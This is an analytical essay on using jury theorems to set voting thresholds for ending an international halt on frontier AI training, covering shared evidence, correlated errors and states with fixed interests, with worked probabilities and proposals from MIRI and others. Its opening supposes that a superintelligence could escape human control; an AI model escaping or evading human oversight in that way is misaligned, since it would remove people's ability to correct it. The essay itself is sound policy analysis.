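# Jury theorems and votes on ending an AI halt: the problems of shared evidence and national interest

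## The argument that many states voting are likely to be right

An AI halt is an international agreement that forbids or caps the training of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, until its members lift it. No such agreement is in force, but several groups have drafted or called for one, mostly because they fear that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every mental task, would escape human control. The proposals usually limit computation, because training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

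A halt of this kind needs a way to end, because most of its supporters still want the benefits of advanced AI later. Some body therefore has to decide when training may resume. If the member states decide by ballot, they hold a resumption vote. The proposal to lift or relax the halt passes if at least k of the n voting states vote yes, where k is the threshold, and otherwise the halt stands. With 15 members, a simple majority is a threshold of 8 and unanimity is a threshold of 15.

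Such a vote can go wrong in two ways. A false resumption lifts the halt when training is not safe enough, and a false prolongation keeps the halt when it is. For anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, a false resumption is far worse, because there may be no chance to correct it, while a later vote can undo a false prolongation. But prolonging the halt deprives the world of whatever advanced AI would have brought, and Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of ending the halt against the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite it. Raising the threshold for ending the halt makes false resumption rarer and false prolongation more common, so the drafters of a treaty have to choose one between a bare majority and unanimity.

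Jury theorems seem to offer a principled way to choose the stopping point. A jury theorem is a mathematical result on how the reliability of a group's vote depends on the group's size and on assumptions about its voters. The best-known ones show that, under the right conditions, many fallible voters together are much more reliable than any one of them.

### Condorcet's theorem and what it assumes

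The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the original theorem in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives its modern form. A group chooses by majority between two alternatives, one of which is correct. If each voter picks the correct one with the same probability p, greater than one half, and independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

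Each vote is like a toss of a coin that leans towards the truth, and the more tosses there are, the less likely it is that the wrong side comes up more often. If p is 0.7, a single voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three 78%, in a group of five 84% and in a group of fifteen 95%. If p is 0.55, the majority in a group of fifteen is right only 65% of the time. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse. When p is 0.4, the majority in a group of fifteen is right only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for a single voter.

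There are four premises in this, and a resumption vote strains each of them somewhere.

There must be a correct answer that does not depend on how the vote goes. Whether training is "safe enough" is partly a forecast and partly a value judgment. Two governments could both put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and still vote differently, because one would accept that risk and the other would not. Neither has made a mistake that the other votes could outweigh. The usual remedy is to settle the standard before the vote. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a survey of ways to end a halt, Finke (2026) considers asking a council of experts how likely unrestricted development is to lead to human extinction over, say, the next 25 years. That question has a correct answer of a sort. Finke also recognizes that governments might dislike this approach, because they may weigh mass unemployment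 against rogue AI differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and would then see the council's verdict as a loss of sovereignty.

Competence, the probability p that a voter judges the question correctly, must exceed one half. For the theorem to apply to a resumption vote, each state must be more likely right than wrong both when training is safe and when it is unsafe. A state that votes no whatever the evidence would be right 80% of the time if training were unsafe in four cases out of five, but its vote would carry no information about whether training is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out competence in each case as a separate and stronger premise than competence on average.

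Votes are independent if, given the true answer, one voter's error does not make another's more likely. A secret ballot does not guarantee independence, because many voters can still be misled by the same evidence, such as a faulty test report that every government has read.

Finally, voters must vote sincerely, each for what it believes to be correct. States with an interest in the outcome may not, because their votes depend on what they stand to gain or lose. Even voters who want only the right outcome can have a reason to vote against their own judgment. The entry's example is a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four, which would mean that four competent colleagues believe in innocence, making innocence likelier than she had thought. So she votes to acquit. If everyone reasons like this, the jury acquits a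 defendant whom all of its members think guilty. This outcome is unstable, since the juror's reasoning assumes that her colleagues vote sincerely. Another common reply is that a single vote in a large electorate so rarely decides anything that people just express their opinion. That reply is weaker for a small group of governments. Among fifteen states of competence 0.7 under simple majority, any one state's vote is decisive about 6% of the time, and foreign ministries have staff who can work out how to vote strategically.

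### Fifteen states

Suppose all four premises hold. Fifteen states vote, each judges correctly with probability 0.7 whether training is safe or unsafe, and their errors are independent. When each of n voters says yes with probability q, the chance of at least k yes votes is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

P(at least k yes) = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i voters out of n. If training is safe, a yes is the correct vote, so q = 0.7 and the formula gives the chance that a safe resumption passes. If training is unsafe, a yes is an error, so q = 0.3 and the formula gives the chance of a false resumption.

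| Threshold (of 15) | False resumption, if training is unsafe | Resumption passes, if training is safe | False prolongation, if training is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.37% | 72% | 28% |
| 12 | 0.009% | 30% | 70% |
| 15 | about 1 in 70 million | 0.5% | 99.5% |

A drafter will want to use this table to choose a voting threshold. Raising the threshold from 8 votes to 10 cuts false resumption by a factor of almost fourteen and still lets most safe resumptions through, which looks like a good trade. Raising it to 12 cuts false resumption by another factor of forty but rejects a safe resumption more often than not, and requiring unanimity is close to a permanent ban.

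One can even make the choice of threshold look like a calculation rather than a political decision. If safe and unsafe are equally likely before anyone votes, each yes multiplies the odds that training is safe by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each no divides them by the same amount. With k yes votes out of 15, the odds are then (7/3)^(2k − 15) to 1, which is about 2 to 1 for 8 yes votes, 69 to 1 for 10 and 2,050 to 1 for 12. Resumption is the better bet once the odds of safety exceed the ratio of the harm of a false resumption to the harm of a false prolongation. Somebody who thinks a false resumption is 50 times as bad should therefore set the threshold at 10, and somebody who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad should set it at 12.

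This result depends on the assumed competence of 0.7, which is a guess because nobody has a record of governments judging whether frontier training is safe. If competence is really 0.6, twelve yes votes give odds of 38 to 1 instead of 2,050 to 1. A drafter who wanted odds of 1,000 to 1 would then have less than a twentieth of that, under the same rule and with the same vote count.

Repeated votes make the result look even better. Suppose the fifteen states vote once a year for ten years with a threshold of 12, and their errors are independent from year to year. If training stays unsafe throughout, the chance that some vote lifts the halt is about 0.09%. If training is safe throughout, the chance is 97%. This looks nearly perfect for states that are each wrong 30% of the time, but it requires 150 independent judgments, and a ministry that misreads the evidence this year is rather likely to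 misread it next year too. Under simple majority, repetition is dangerous because the supporters of resumption need to win only once. Ten votes on unsafe training would give a false resumption about 40% of the time.

### From juries to states

Condorcet's voters were individuals, but two American law professors, Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, applied his argument to governments. American courts were fiercely divided over whether judges should consult foreign law, and *The Law of Other States* (Posner and Sunstein 2006) presented a formal argument for doing so. If a large majority of states have made the same decision based on the same belief, and the states are well motivated, the theorem gives good reason to think that the decision is correct. The "other states" include both American states and foreign nations.

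Posner and Sunstein required that states judge from private information, be relevantly similar, and decide independently instead of copying one another. Applying these conditions, Posner and Sunstein gave qualified support to American state courts' routine practice of looking at one another's law, and raised questions about the Supreme Court's use of foreign law.

A resumption vote meets some of the three conditions more easily than others. Similarity is in one respect easier to meet than in Posner and Sunstein's own case, where courts consult the laws of other countries. A speed limit that suits one country may not suit another, so a court can learn only a limited amount from how many countries have adopted it. An uncontrollable AI, however, would threaten every state wherever it was trained, and the correct answer to the safety question is the same for all. Procedures such as a simultaneous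 and secret ballot can reduce copying. Private information is the hardest condition to meet. States that pass a law at home learn something from living with it, but a state voting on frontier AI has no comparable experience unless it has its own laboratories, testers or spies. Posner and Sunstein also put the phrase "well motivated" in their premise, though not in their list of conditions, and the argument depends heavily on it when the voters include both the countries that lead in AI and the countries that fear being left behind.

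Rosenkranz, in *Condorcet and the Constitution*, replied that the American Constitution rejects central premises of Condorcet's argument and does not make foreign governments its jurors. Posner and Sunstein (2007), in *On Learning from Others*, answered that Condorcet's influence on the founders, or lack of it, has no bearing on whether the theorem gives courts a reason to treat foreign decisions as useful information. They disagree about who has standing to be a juror, which a treaty would settle by naming its voters. The three conditions would still have to be met.

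### Decision rules in actual proposals

The people who draft halts have chosen their rules on grounds other than the theorem, which may suggest that it is not the natural basis for a threshold.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft treaty leaves the conditions for ending the halt open but suggests several: a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) with years of success, an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to continue development. Article III gives power over the agreement to an Executive Council, which would therefore judge whether the world has met these conditions. The Council's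 first members are the United States and China. Every proactive decision requires consensus, and without it nothing changes. A technical body can propose new limits on training, but each Council member can veto its decisions. Amendments take effect when the Council agrees on them. Other parties may recommend amendments, and the Council may invite some of them to join its debates, but they cannot vote.

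The treaty has no end date, so a deadlock between Washington and Beijing keeps the halt in place. A party can withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it must then give up or disable its large chip clusters, which makes withdrawal a poor way to resume training. The Council can also grow, but MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes its membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two powers. Scher and colleagues justify the rule on grounds of power and stability. They argue that no AI agreement can work without these two countries, that a small council can adapt the treaty quickly, and that the need for consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

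Finke looked at eight treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found that none specifies criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mostly deal with withdrawal by a single state. For AI, he distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the cap on computation by a step, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. He grades possible conditions on accuracy (whether they track the real risk), preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, in that order of priority. A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to absorb shocks, scores high on accuracy but low on precedent.

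Finke recommends combining the two. The agreement runs for five years, during which a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing the halt. The parties must then agree to those conditions, and if they cannot, they may extend the halt by two years or terminate it. Finke wants the parties' agreement because some will believe in the risk more strongly than others, and a single organisation acting alone might set conditions that are too lax or too strict. If agreement among all the signatories seems unattainable, he would let a designated subset of them decide. This is closer to an argument from numbers than anything in MIRI's draft, but it relies on balancing different convictions rather than on different errors cancelling out, as Condorcet's argument does.

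The two schemes also differ in what happens when the states fail to agree, and this matters more than the size of the majority. The halt continues under MIRI's draft, but under Finke's, read literally, it ends at the five-year limit. Suppose the same fifteen states vote on extending the halt, and an extension needs 12 votes. If training is unsafe, each state votes to extend with probability 0.7, and the extension fails 70% of the time. Requiring 12 votes therefore almost rules out false resumption when the halt continues by default, but makes it more likely than not when the halt lapses by default. This rule is equivalent to a resumption vote with a threshold of 4, because any four states can end the halt by declining to extend it.

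The shortest proposal, and the one with the widest support, came in October 2025, when a long list of scientists, politicians, religious leaders and artists called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the ban should stay until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The signatories did not specify who would vote or what majority would be needed. A jury theorem could in principle support treating agreement among many scientists as evidence of safety, provided the scientists reached their views separately. Public support is a matter of consent, which people can reasonably withhold even from something perfectly safe.

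None of the three proposals derives its rule from a jury theorem. MIRI's could hardly have done so, because Condorcet's theorem describes how a majority becomes more reliable as voters join, and a majority of MIRI's two-member council is both members. If the two governments have competence 0.7 and make independent errors, the consensus rule approves an unsafe resumption 9% of the time and a safe one 49% of the time. One government deciding alone would approve them 30% and 70% of the time, so adding the second makes the council more cautious but delays safe resumptions. To match the 0.37% rate of false resumption that fifteen states achieve with a threshold of 10, each of the two governments would have to be right about 94% of the time when training is unsafe. The rule's safety therefore depends almost entirely on the judgment of the two governments with the most at stake. Enlarging the council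 would not bring the gain Condorcet describes if it still decided by consensus. A safe resumption would pass 34% of the time with three members and about 0.5% of the time with fifteen.

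## What theory says when voters share their evidence

Of the four premises behind the fifteen-state table, independence is the hardest for a treaty to arrange, because even a secret ballot does not give each government its own evidence.

### From the truth to the evidence to the votes

Condorcet's theorem treats each juror as if she had her own separate evidence about the crime. A thousand jurors would then bring a thousand pieces of evidence, and combining them would settle the case. But real jurors hear the same witnesses, and the law usually forbids them to use anything else, so a thousand jurors have no more evidence than twelve. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004), the standard treatment of this problem, works out how the theorem changes in that situation.

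They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first causally affects the second. In Condorcet's model, an arrow runs directly from the truth to each vote. In theirs, an arrow runs from the truth to a body of evidence, and others run from the evidence to the votes, so the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. The votes are therefore independent given the evidence, but not given only the truth. Suppose an outsider knows that the defendant is guilty and watches the first ten jurors vote to acquit. She will infer that the evidence is badly misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. Under Condorcet's independence assumption, she could learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

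Competence also needs a new definition. Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer who does not know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. A voter's competence p is the probability that her vote matches the ideal observer's, and it must exceed one half for every possible body of evidence. The ideal observer can still be wrong. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and that person has no alibi, the ideal observer may well convict.

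In an earlier draft with the same title, Dietrich and List (2002) described the ideal observer as someone who starts with a prior probability of guilt, updates it on the evidence and convicts only if the result meets a chosen standard of proof. The best reading of the evidence therefore depends partly on a value judgment, which is another reason for a treaty to fix its standard of safety before anyone votes. The draft also allows for voters who have seen only part of the evidence, such as a government that has read two of five published evaluations, as long as they use nothing from outside the common pool.

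The limit on a group's reliability follows quickly. Suppose training is safe, and let s be the probability that the evidence then points to safety. With probability s, each voter independently votes correctly with probability p, which is above one half, so by Condorcet's own theorem the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as voters join. With probability 1 − s the evidence points the wrong way. The voters read it just as well as before, and for that very reason the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The overall chance of a correct majority therefore approaches s · 1 + (1 − s) · 0, which is s. A growing group converges on the best reading of the evidence, and it is right as often as the evidence is. For a group of n voters, the exact formula is a mixture of two binomials:

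P(exactly v yes votes, if training is safe) = s · C(n, v) · p^v · (1 − p)^(n − v) + (1 − s) · C(n, v) · (1 − p)^v · p^(n − v)

Unless s is 1, this gives a correct majority less often than Condorcet's model does with the same p.

### Fifteen states, one body of evidence

In this example, the fifteen states from the earlier table have competence 0.7, and when training is unsafe, the shared evidence points to safety one time in ten, a figure chosen only for illustration. When that happens, each state errs with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3. A state's average chance of error is therefore 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, so the fair comparison is with independent voters who each err 34% of the time. The last column of the table covers a worse case, in which misleading evidence convinces every state.

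| Threshold (of 15) | False resumption, shared evidence | False resumption, independent voters with the same average error | False resumption, if misleading evidence convinces every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 1.0% | 10.3% |
| 12 | 3.0% | 0.035% | 10.0% |
| 15 | 0.05% | about 1 in 11 million | 10.0% |

Sharing evidence multiplies the rate of false resumption by less than 1.5 under simple majority, but by about 85 at a threshold of 12. A drafter who overlooks the shared evidence will therefore underestimate this risk by the largest factor at high thresholds, which a cautious drafter would want.

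A higher threshold still corrects for differences in how states read the evidence. When the evidence is sound, moving from 8 votes to 12 cuts false resumption from 5% to 0.009%. When the evidence is misleading, the same move cuts it only from 95% to 30%. Even that protection is partly luck, because it comes from states that misread the evidence and so vote correctly by accident. It would largely disappear if states read the evidence better. If competence rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the overall rate of false resumption at a threshold of 12 would rise from 3.0% to 9.4%. In the last column, every state follows the evidence even when it is misleading, and no threshold, including unanimity, brings the rate below 10%.

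The effect on the odds is harsher still. Suppose that the evidence also misleads one time in ten when training is safe, and that safe and unsafe are equally likely beforehand. Let L stand for (7/3)^(2k − 15), the odds that k yes votes gave when errors were independent. The odds of safety are now

(0.9 · L + 0.1) / (0.1 · L + 0.9)

These odds never exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, however large L grows. Ten yes votes give odds of 8 to 1 and twelve give just under 9 to 1, where the calculation for independent votes gave 69 to 1 and 2,050 to 1. Somebody who thinks a false resumption is 50 times as bad as a false prolongation, and who earlier set the threshold at 10, now has no acceptable threshold. She would have one only if the evidence misled less than about 2% of the time. Dietrich and List make the same point about reasonable doubt when they argue that even a unanimous jury of ten million cannot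 justify a conviction if the evidence is not good enough.

Repeated votes also become riskier when states share evidence. With independent errors, ten annual votes at a threshold of 12 had a total probability of only 0.09% of lifting an unsafe halt. If the same body of evidence stays in use for the whole decade and each state rereads it every year, the total probability rises to 9.8%, because if the evidence is misleading, each vote has a 30% chance of passing and at least one of the ten almost certainly will. Using new evidence every year raises the total to 26% if each new body of evidence has its own 10% chance of misleading.

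### Competence or independence, but not both

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argued that separate justifications for competence and independence cannot be combined, because the theorem needs both premises to hold under the same notion of probability. Judges count as competent because they get most cases right, which is a claim about a case drawn from a large class. The argument for independence concerns one particular case, where nothing is left to tie the judges' errors together once we hold fixed the evidence and everything else about the trial.

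Suppose we take a single case and hold fixed everything that could affect more than one voter, including the documents, the debate beforehand and the temperature of the room. Only private causes remain, such as one judge's bad night's sleep, so we can safely assume that the votes are independent. But whether the voters are competent in this case depends on whether the evidence is misleading, and we can't know that without already knowing the right answer. An observer who sees strong evidence of safety can predict that nearly every state will vote yes. She can infer that the states' competence is close to 1 or close to 0, but she can't tell which.

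If the case is instead drawn at random from a class, competence becomes plausible, because misleading cases are presumably a minority. Dietrich adds that anyone who noticed he was usually wrong could reverse his judgments. But independence now fails. If 99 of 100 voters have got a case wrong, its evidence is probably misleading, so the last voter is probably wrong too.

A treaty drafter is in the second situation. She chooses a voting threshold years before the vote, without knowing what evidence the states will have, so she must give up the assumption of independence. The assumption of competence is also less secure for her than for Dietrich's courts, because a government cannot learn from experience that it is usually wrong about superintelligence and start voting against its own judgment.

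Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, then looked for premises that could all be true at once. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2012), they assume only that votes are independent given the whole problem, which consists of the truth and all the common causes of the votes. In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), they defend this kind of assumption with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that things that do not affect one another become independent once we condition on all their common causes. They also point out that uncorrelated votes would be a bad sign, because competent voters should agree fairly often simply by tracking the same truth.

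When voters share evidence, their competence varies from problem to problem, and good average competence no longer ensures that larger groups do better. Suppose each voter is right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones, and half of all problems are easy. A single voter is then right 74% of the time overall, a majority of fifteen 73%, and a majority of 193, the number of members of the United Nations, about 70%. As the group grows further, its accuracy falls towards 50%, because a very large group gets almost every difficult problem wrong.

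To exclude such cases, Dietrich and Spiekermann require that competence be at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall below it by the same amount. A competence of 0.6, for example, must be at least as likely as one of 0.4. They also assume that all voters are equally competent on any given problem. They prove that, under these assumptions, the majority's reliability never falls as the group grows, and that it approaches the share of problems that are easy, meaning those on which competence exceeds one half. (Problems on which it is exactly one half count for half.) If 80% of problems are easy and competence is below one half on the rest, even a very large group is right only about 80% of the time.

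The fifteen states meet this condition, since their competence on unsafe training is 0.7 with probability 0.9 and 0.3 with probability 0.1. One state alone judges correctly 66% of the time and a majority of fifteen does so 86% of the time, but adding more states can never raise that above 90%. This improvement is probably the most that a defensible jury theorem can offer here. The theorem covers only simple majority and gives no guidance on a supermajority. Its condition on competence is also an assumption about how often circumstances mislead governments, which nobody can check in advance for frontier AI.

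Under Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, discussion before a vote can help the voters, although it looks dangerous in Condorcet's framework because it gives them common influences. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat the discussion as part of the problem the voters face and ask only whether it makes difficult problems easier. A conference at which governments go through the test results together could therefore improve their vote even while it makes their opinions more alike.

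### How many votes are fifteen votes?

A single number can convey roughly how much information a correlated group has. Let rho be the error correlation between any two voters, from 0 when their errors are independent to 1 when they are identical. If each vote has variance σ², the variance of the average of n votes is

(σ² / n) · (1 + (n − 1) · rho)

The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

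m = n / (1 + (n − 1) · rho)

When the correlation rho is 0.5, fifteen states count for 15/8, or about 1.9, independent votes, and all 193 members of the United Nations count for 193/97, or about 1.99. The effective number of votes never exceeds 1/rho, however many states join. When rho is 0.1, the limit is ten, and fifteen states already count for about six. Researchers have measured such correlations for panels of AI models, but nobody has measured them for governments judging AI safety.

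A correlation of 0.5 is easier to picture as voters copying an opinion leader. In a common model, each voter adopts the leader's view with some probability and otherwise judges for itself. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, showed that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation is the square of that probability. A correlation of 0.5 would then arise if each state followed, say, one ally's intelligence service about 71% of the time.

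Much less copying is enough to do harm. When the leader is wrong, a voter of competence 0.7 who follows the leader with probability π is right with probability (1 − π) · 0.7. This is above one half only if π is below 2/7, so a large majority can overrule a mistaken leader only if its members follow that leader less than about 29% of the time. That means a correlation below about 0.08, which is also the figure Karge's general bound gives.

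The effective number describes the variance of an average, while a resumption vote depends on whether a count reaches a threshold, so the effective number can be a very poor guide to the vote's outcome. In the example with misleading evidence, the covariance between two states' errors is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4², or 0.0144, and the variance of each is 0.34 × 0.66, or 0.2244. The correlation is therefore only 0.064, which gives 193 states an effective number of between 14 and 15. When resuming is unsafe, fifteen independent voters with the same average error and a two-thirds threshold would lift the halt 1.0% of the time. The 193 states, with the same threshold and their shared evidence, would lift it about 8.5% of the time.

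The correlation between pairs of voters also does not determine how often a majority is right. Kaniovski (2009), in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes*, proved that for a jury of any size there are patterns of voting in which the reliability of a simple majority does not depend on the pairwise correlation. Reliability depends heavily on how often three, ten or all of the voters err together, which cannot be worked out from the pairwise correlation alone. The effective number is a useful warning against treating every vote as independent evidence, but a drafter cannot use it to choose a threshold.

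### When everyone agrees

In the cases considered so far, additional yes votes eventually stop raising the odds of safety, but they never lower them. Under a slightly different assumption, they do eventually lower the odds, and a unanimous vote is weaker evidence of safety than a divided one.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed police line-ups. They used a figure from earlier experiments, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and estimated that a witness picks out an innocent one 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, so that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect whether he is guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt then never reaches 95%, however many witnesses all pick the suspect. If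 only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The same reasoning applies to the fifteen states. Suppose each has competence 0.7, and there is a 1% chance of a common fault, such as a flawed test that all of them trust, which makes every state vote yes with probability 0.9 whether training is safe or not. The table compares the odds of safety in this case with those in the two earlier cases, starting from even odds each time.

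| Yes votes (of 15) | Independent errors | Evidence that misleads 10% of the time | 1% chance of a fault that makes almost every state vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 67 to 1 |
| 11 | 377 to 1 | 8.8 to 1 | 216 to 1 |
| 12 | 2,050 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 124 to 1 |
| 13 | 11,200 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| 14 | 60,800 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 15 | 331,000 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

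The odds in the last column peak at eleven yes votes and then fall sharply. Fifteen states of competence 0.7 should rarely all vote yes, even when training is safe, so a unanimous yes vote makes the fault a serious explanation. The odds in the middle column level off because states vote yes at the same rate whether the evidence of safety is sound or misleading, so even a unanimous vote doesn't help distinguish the two.

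Unanimity is therefore a bad sign only if a common fault is more likely than the truth to produce agreement, which may not be the case in a resumption vote. If a safe system came with a proof that any competent ministry could follow, we would expect all fifteen governments to vote yes, and their agreement would be little evidence against the system's safety. Suspicion is more reasonable when the question is known to be hard and governments that normally disagree suddenly agree.

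Gunn and colleagues conclude that a decision rule exposed to such faults needs an upper threshold as well as a lower one. Their precedent is the Sanhedrin, the court of ancient Jewish law, which had 23 judges for most capital cases and acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to convict. This would be an odd rule in a treaty, because a state that wanted to keep the halt could block resumption by voting for it and making the vote unanimous. The Talmud's reason for the custom suggests a more workable rule. A sentence had to wait until the next day, in the hope that someone would find new points for the defence. A treaty could likewise respond to a unanimous yes with a delay, during which people who had no part in producing the evidence look for flaws in it.

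### More voters or more sources

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that the majority still converges on the truth as a group grows, even when votes are correlated, if the average covariance between voters is small enough. In 1993 he replaced independence with a weaker assumption, that the voters are interchangeable, so an observer has no reason to expect one of them to be right rather than another. Dietrich reports that Ladha found a majority of such voters to be more reliable than one voter under certain further conditions, though it does not generally approach certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem generalises this result.

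The most general reply is more optimistic. Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017) proves that, with a suitable voting rule, even strongly correlated groups converge on the right answer if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This condition can hold when people influence one another through a social network that is not too densely connected, or when they deliberate and nobody is too influential. Groups can still converge on the right answer if average competence declines as they grow, as long as it declines slowly enough.

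Pivato's condition fails when all voters share one body of evidence. In the example, the covariance between any two states is 0.0144 whether there are 15 states or 193. It would shrink only if each new member shared its evidence with only a few others. Pivato also describes Kaniovski and Zaigraev's finding that, for one special pattern of correlations, there is a voting quota that cancels the effect of correlation. Nobody knows what pattern governments' errors follow.

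Drafters may be able to reduce false resumptions by having states draw on separate sources of evidence. Suppose the fifteen states draw on three bodies of evidence instead of one. Five states read each, and each misleads with probability 0.1, independently of the other two. The average state is no better informed than before, but false resumption falls from 7.5% to 2.2% at a threshold of 10, and from 3.0% to 0.21% at a threshold of 12. Under simple majority it falls only from 14% to 12.6%, so separate sources work best with a high threshold. However, safe resumptions pass slightly less often, 60% of the time instead of 65% at a threshold of 10.

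Adding voters who share the same evidence helps less. With 193 states and a two-thirds rule, the false resumption rate is 8.5%, slightly worse than with fifteen, although a safe resumption passes more often, about 77% of the time. A second and a third independent testing programme would do more to prevent the halt from being lifted by mistake than another 178 members would.

The groups could also vote separately. Guillermo Owen argued in 1986, as Pivato recounts, that when errors are correlated within subgroups, an indirect vote, like an electoral college, can be more reliable than a direct one. In this example, it is almost no better. Requiring a majority among the readers of each of the three sources gives a false resumption 1.2% of the time and passes a safe one 46% of the time, about the same as a direct vote with a threshold between 10 and 11.

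All of these gains require that the sources fail independently. If three institutes run the same test on the same model, a flaw in the test will mislead all three. A 3% chance of such a flaw when training is unsafe would by itself produce a false resumption 0.9% of the time at a threshold of 12, about four times the rate calculated for three independent sources.

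## What theory says when voters have interests of their own

Separate sources of evidence help only if states vote according to that evidence. A government with something to gain or lose may not vote simply on whether it thinks ending the halt is safe. Its interests can affect its vote in several ways, and these do very different damage.

A government with interests of its own may vote the same way whatever the evidence. A country that earns much of its income from AI chips might back every proposal to resume training, and a country with no AI industry might oppose every one for fear of falling behind. Another government may want what everyone wants, training if it is safe and no training if it is not, but require more or less proof than other governments do. The better outcome may also differ between countries, so that two governments with perfect knowledge of the risks would still vote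 differently, each correctly for its own country. A voting record rarely shows which of these explains a no vote.

### Blocs that never move

Now suppose that only six of the fifteen states judge the evidence, with competence 0.7 and independent errors as in the first example. The other nine have already decided how to vote. The table compares two line-ups of these nine. In the first, four always vote to resume and five to prolong. In the second, seven always vote to resume and two to prolong.

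| Threshold (of 15) | 4 fixed to resume, 5 to prolong: false resumption | Same line-up: safe resumption passes | 7 fixed to resume, 2 to prolong: false resumption | Same line-up: safe resumption passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7% | 74% | 88% | about 100% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 12% | 26% | 93% |
| 12 | never | never | 1.1% | 42% |

Fixed votes change how many of the other states must agree to end the halt. With four certain yes votes, a threshold of 10 requires all six of the open-minded states to agree. With seven certain yes votes, it requires any three of the open-minded states. In the first line-up, five states will always refuse, so a threshold of 12 cannot be met and the halt would last forever, whatever anyone discovered about safety.

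Only three governments have changed sides between the two line-ups. With a threshold of 10 yes votes, this change makes the rate of false resumption 350 times as high. It also changes the odds that training is safe after a given result. Ten yes votes from fifteen truth-seeking states gave odds of 69 to 1. In the first line-up ten yes votes give odds of 161 to 1, since all six open-minded states must have said yes. In the second they give even odds, because the six have split three to three. Somebody who thought the two line-ups equally likely before seeing ten yes votes should put the odds at about 1.6 to 1.

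Choosing a sensible threshold therefore requires counting the blocs first, and the count may be out of date by the time of the vote. A treaty might run for decades, and in that time governments fall, countries that had no data centres build some, and the halt itself changes who would gain from ending it. The rule could in principle adjust to the blocs that exist at the time of the vote, but an official would then have to certify which governments are open to persuasion, and a government is unlikely to agree to be listed as closed to it.

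The blocs also waste information that no threshold can recover. Six independent judgments, each with a 0.7 chance of being right, can give odds of at most 161 to 1, so no rule is acceptable to anyone who thinks a false resumption is 1,000 times as bad as a false prolongation. If all six judgments rely on the same body of evidence, and that evidence misleads one time in ten, the chance of a false resumption rises from 0.07% to 1.2% in the first line-up at a threshold of 10, and from 1.1% to 5.2% in the second at a threshold of 12.

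According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, when errors are independent, the most reliable rule for a choice between two options gives each voter a weight that rises with competence. Under this rule, a state that votes yes equally often whether training is safe or unsafe would get a weight of zero, which is statistically sound but would be very poor diplomacy.

### States that ask for different amounts of proof

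How much proof a state needs before it prefers to end the halt depends on how it weighs the two possible errors. If it thinks wrongly ending the halt is 50 times as bad as wrongly prolonging it, it needs odds of 50 to 1, or about 98% certainty, that ending the halt is right.

Suppose such a state starts from even odds and has evidence that is right 70% of the time. Favourable evidence raises its confidence to 70%, well short of what it needs to vote yes. If it votes on its own evidence alone, it always votes no, so its voting record looks the same as a fixed opponent's. Yet it would vote yes if it could see that ten of the fifteen states had favourable evidence, because the odds would then be 69 to 1 in favour.

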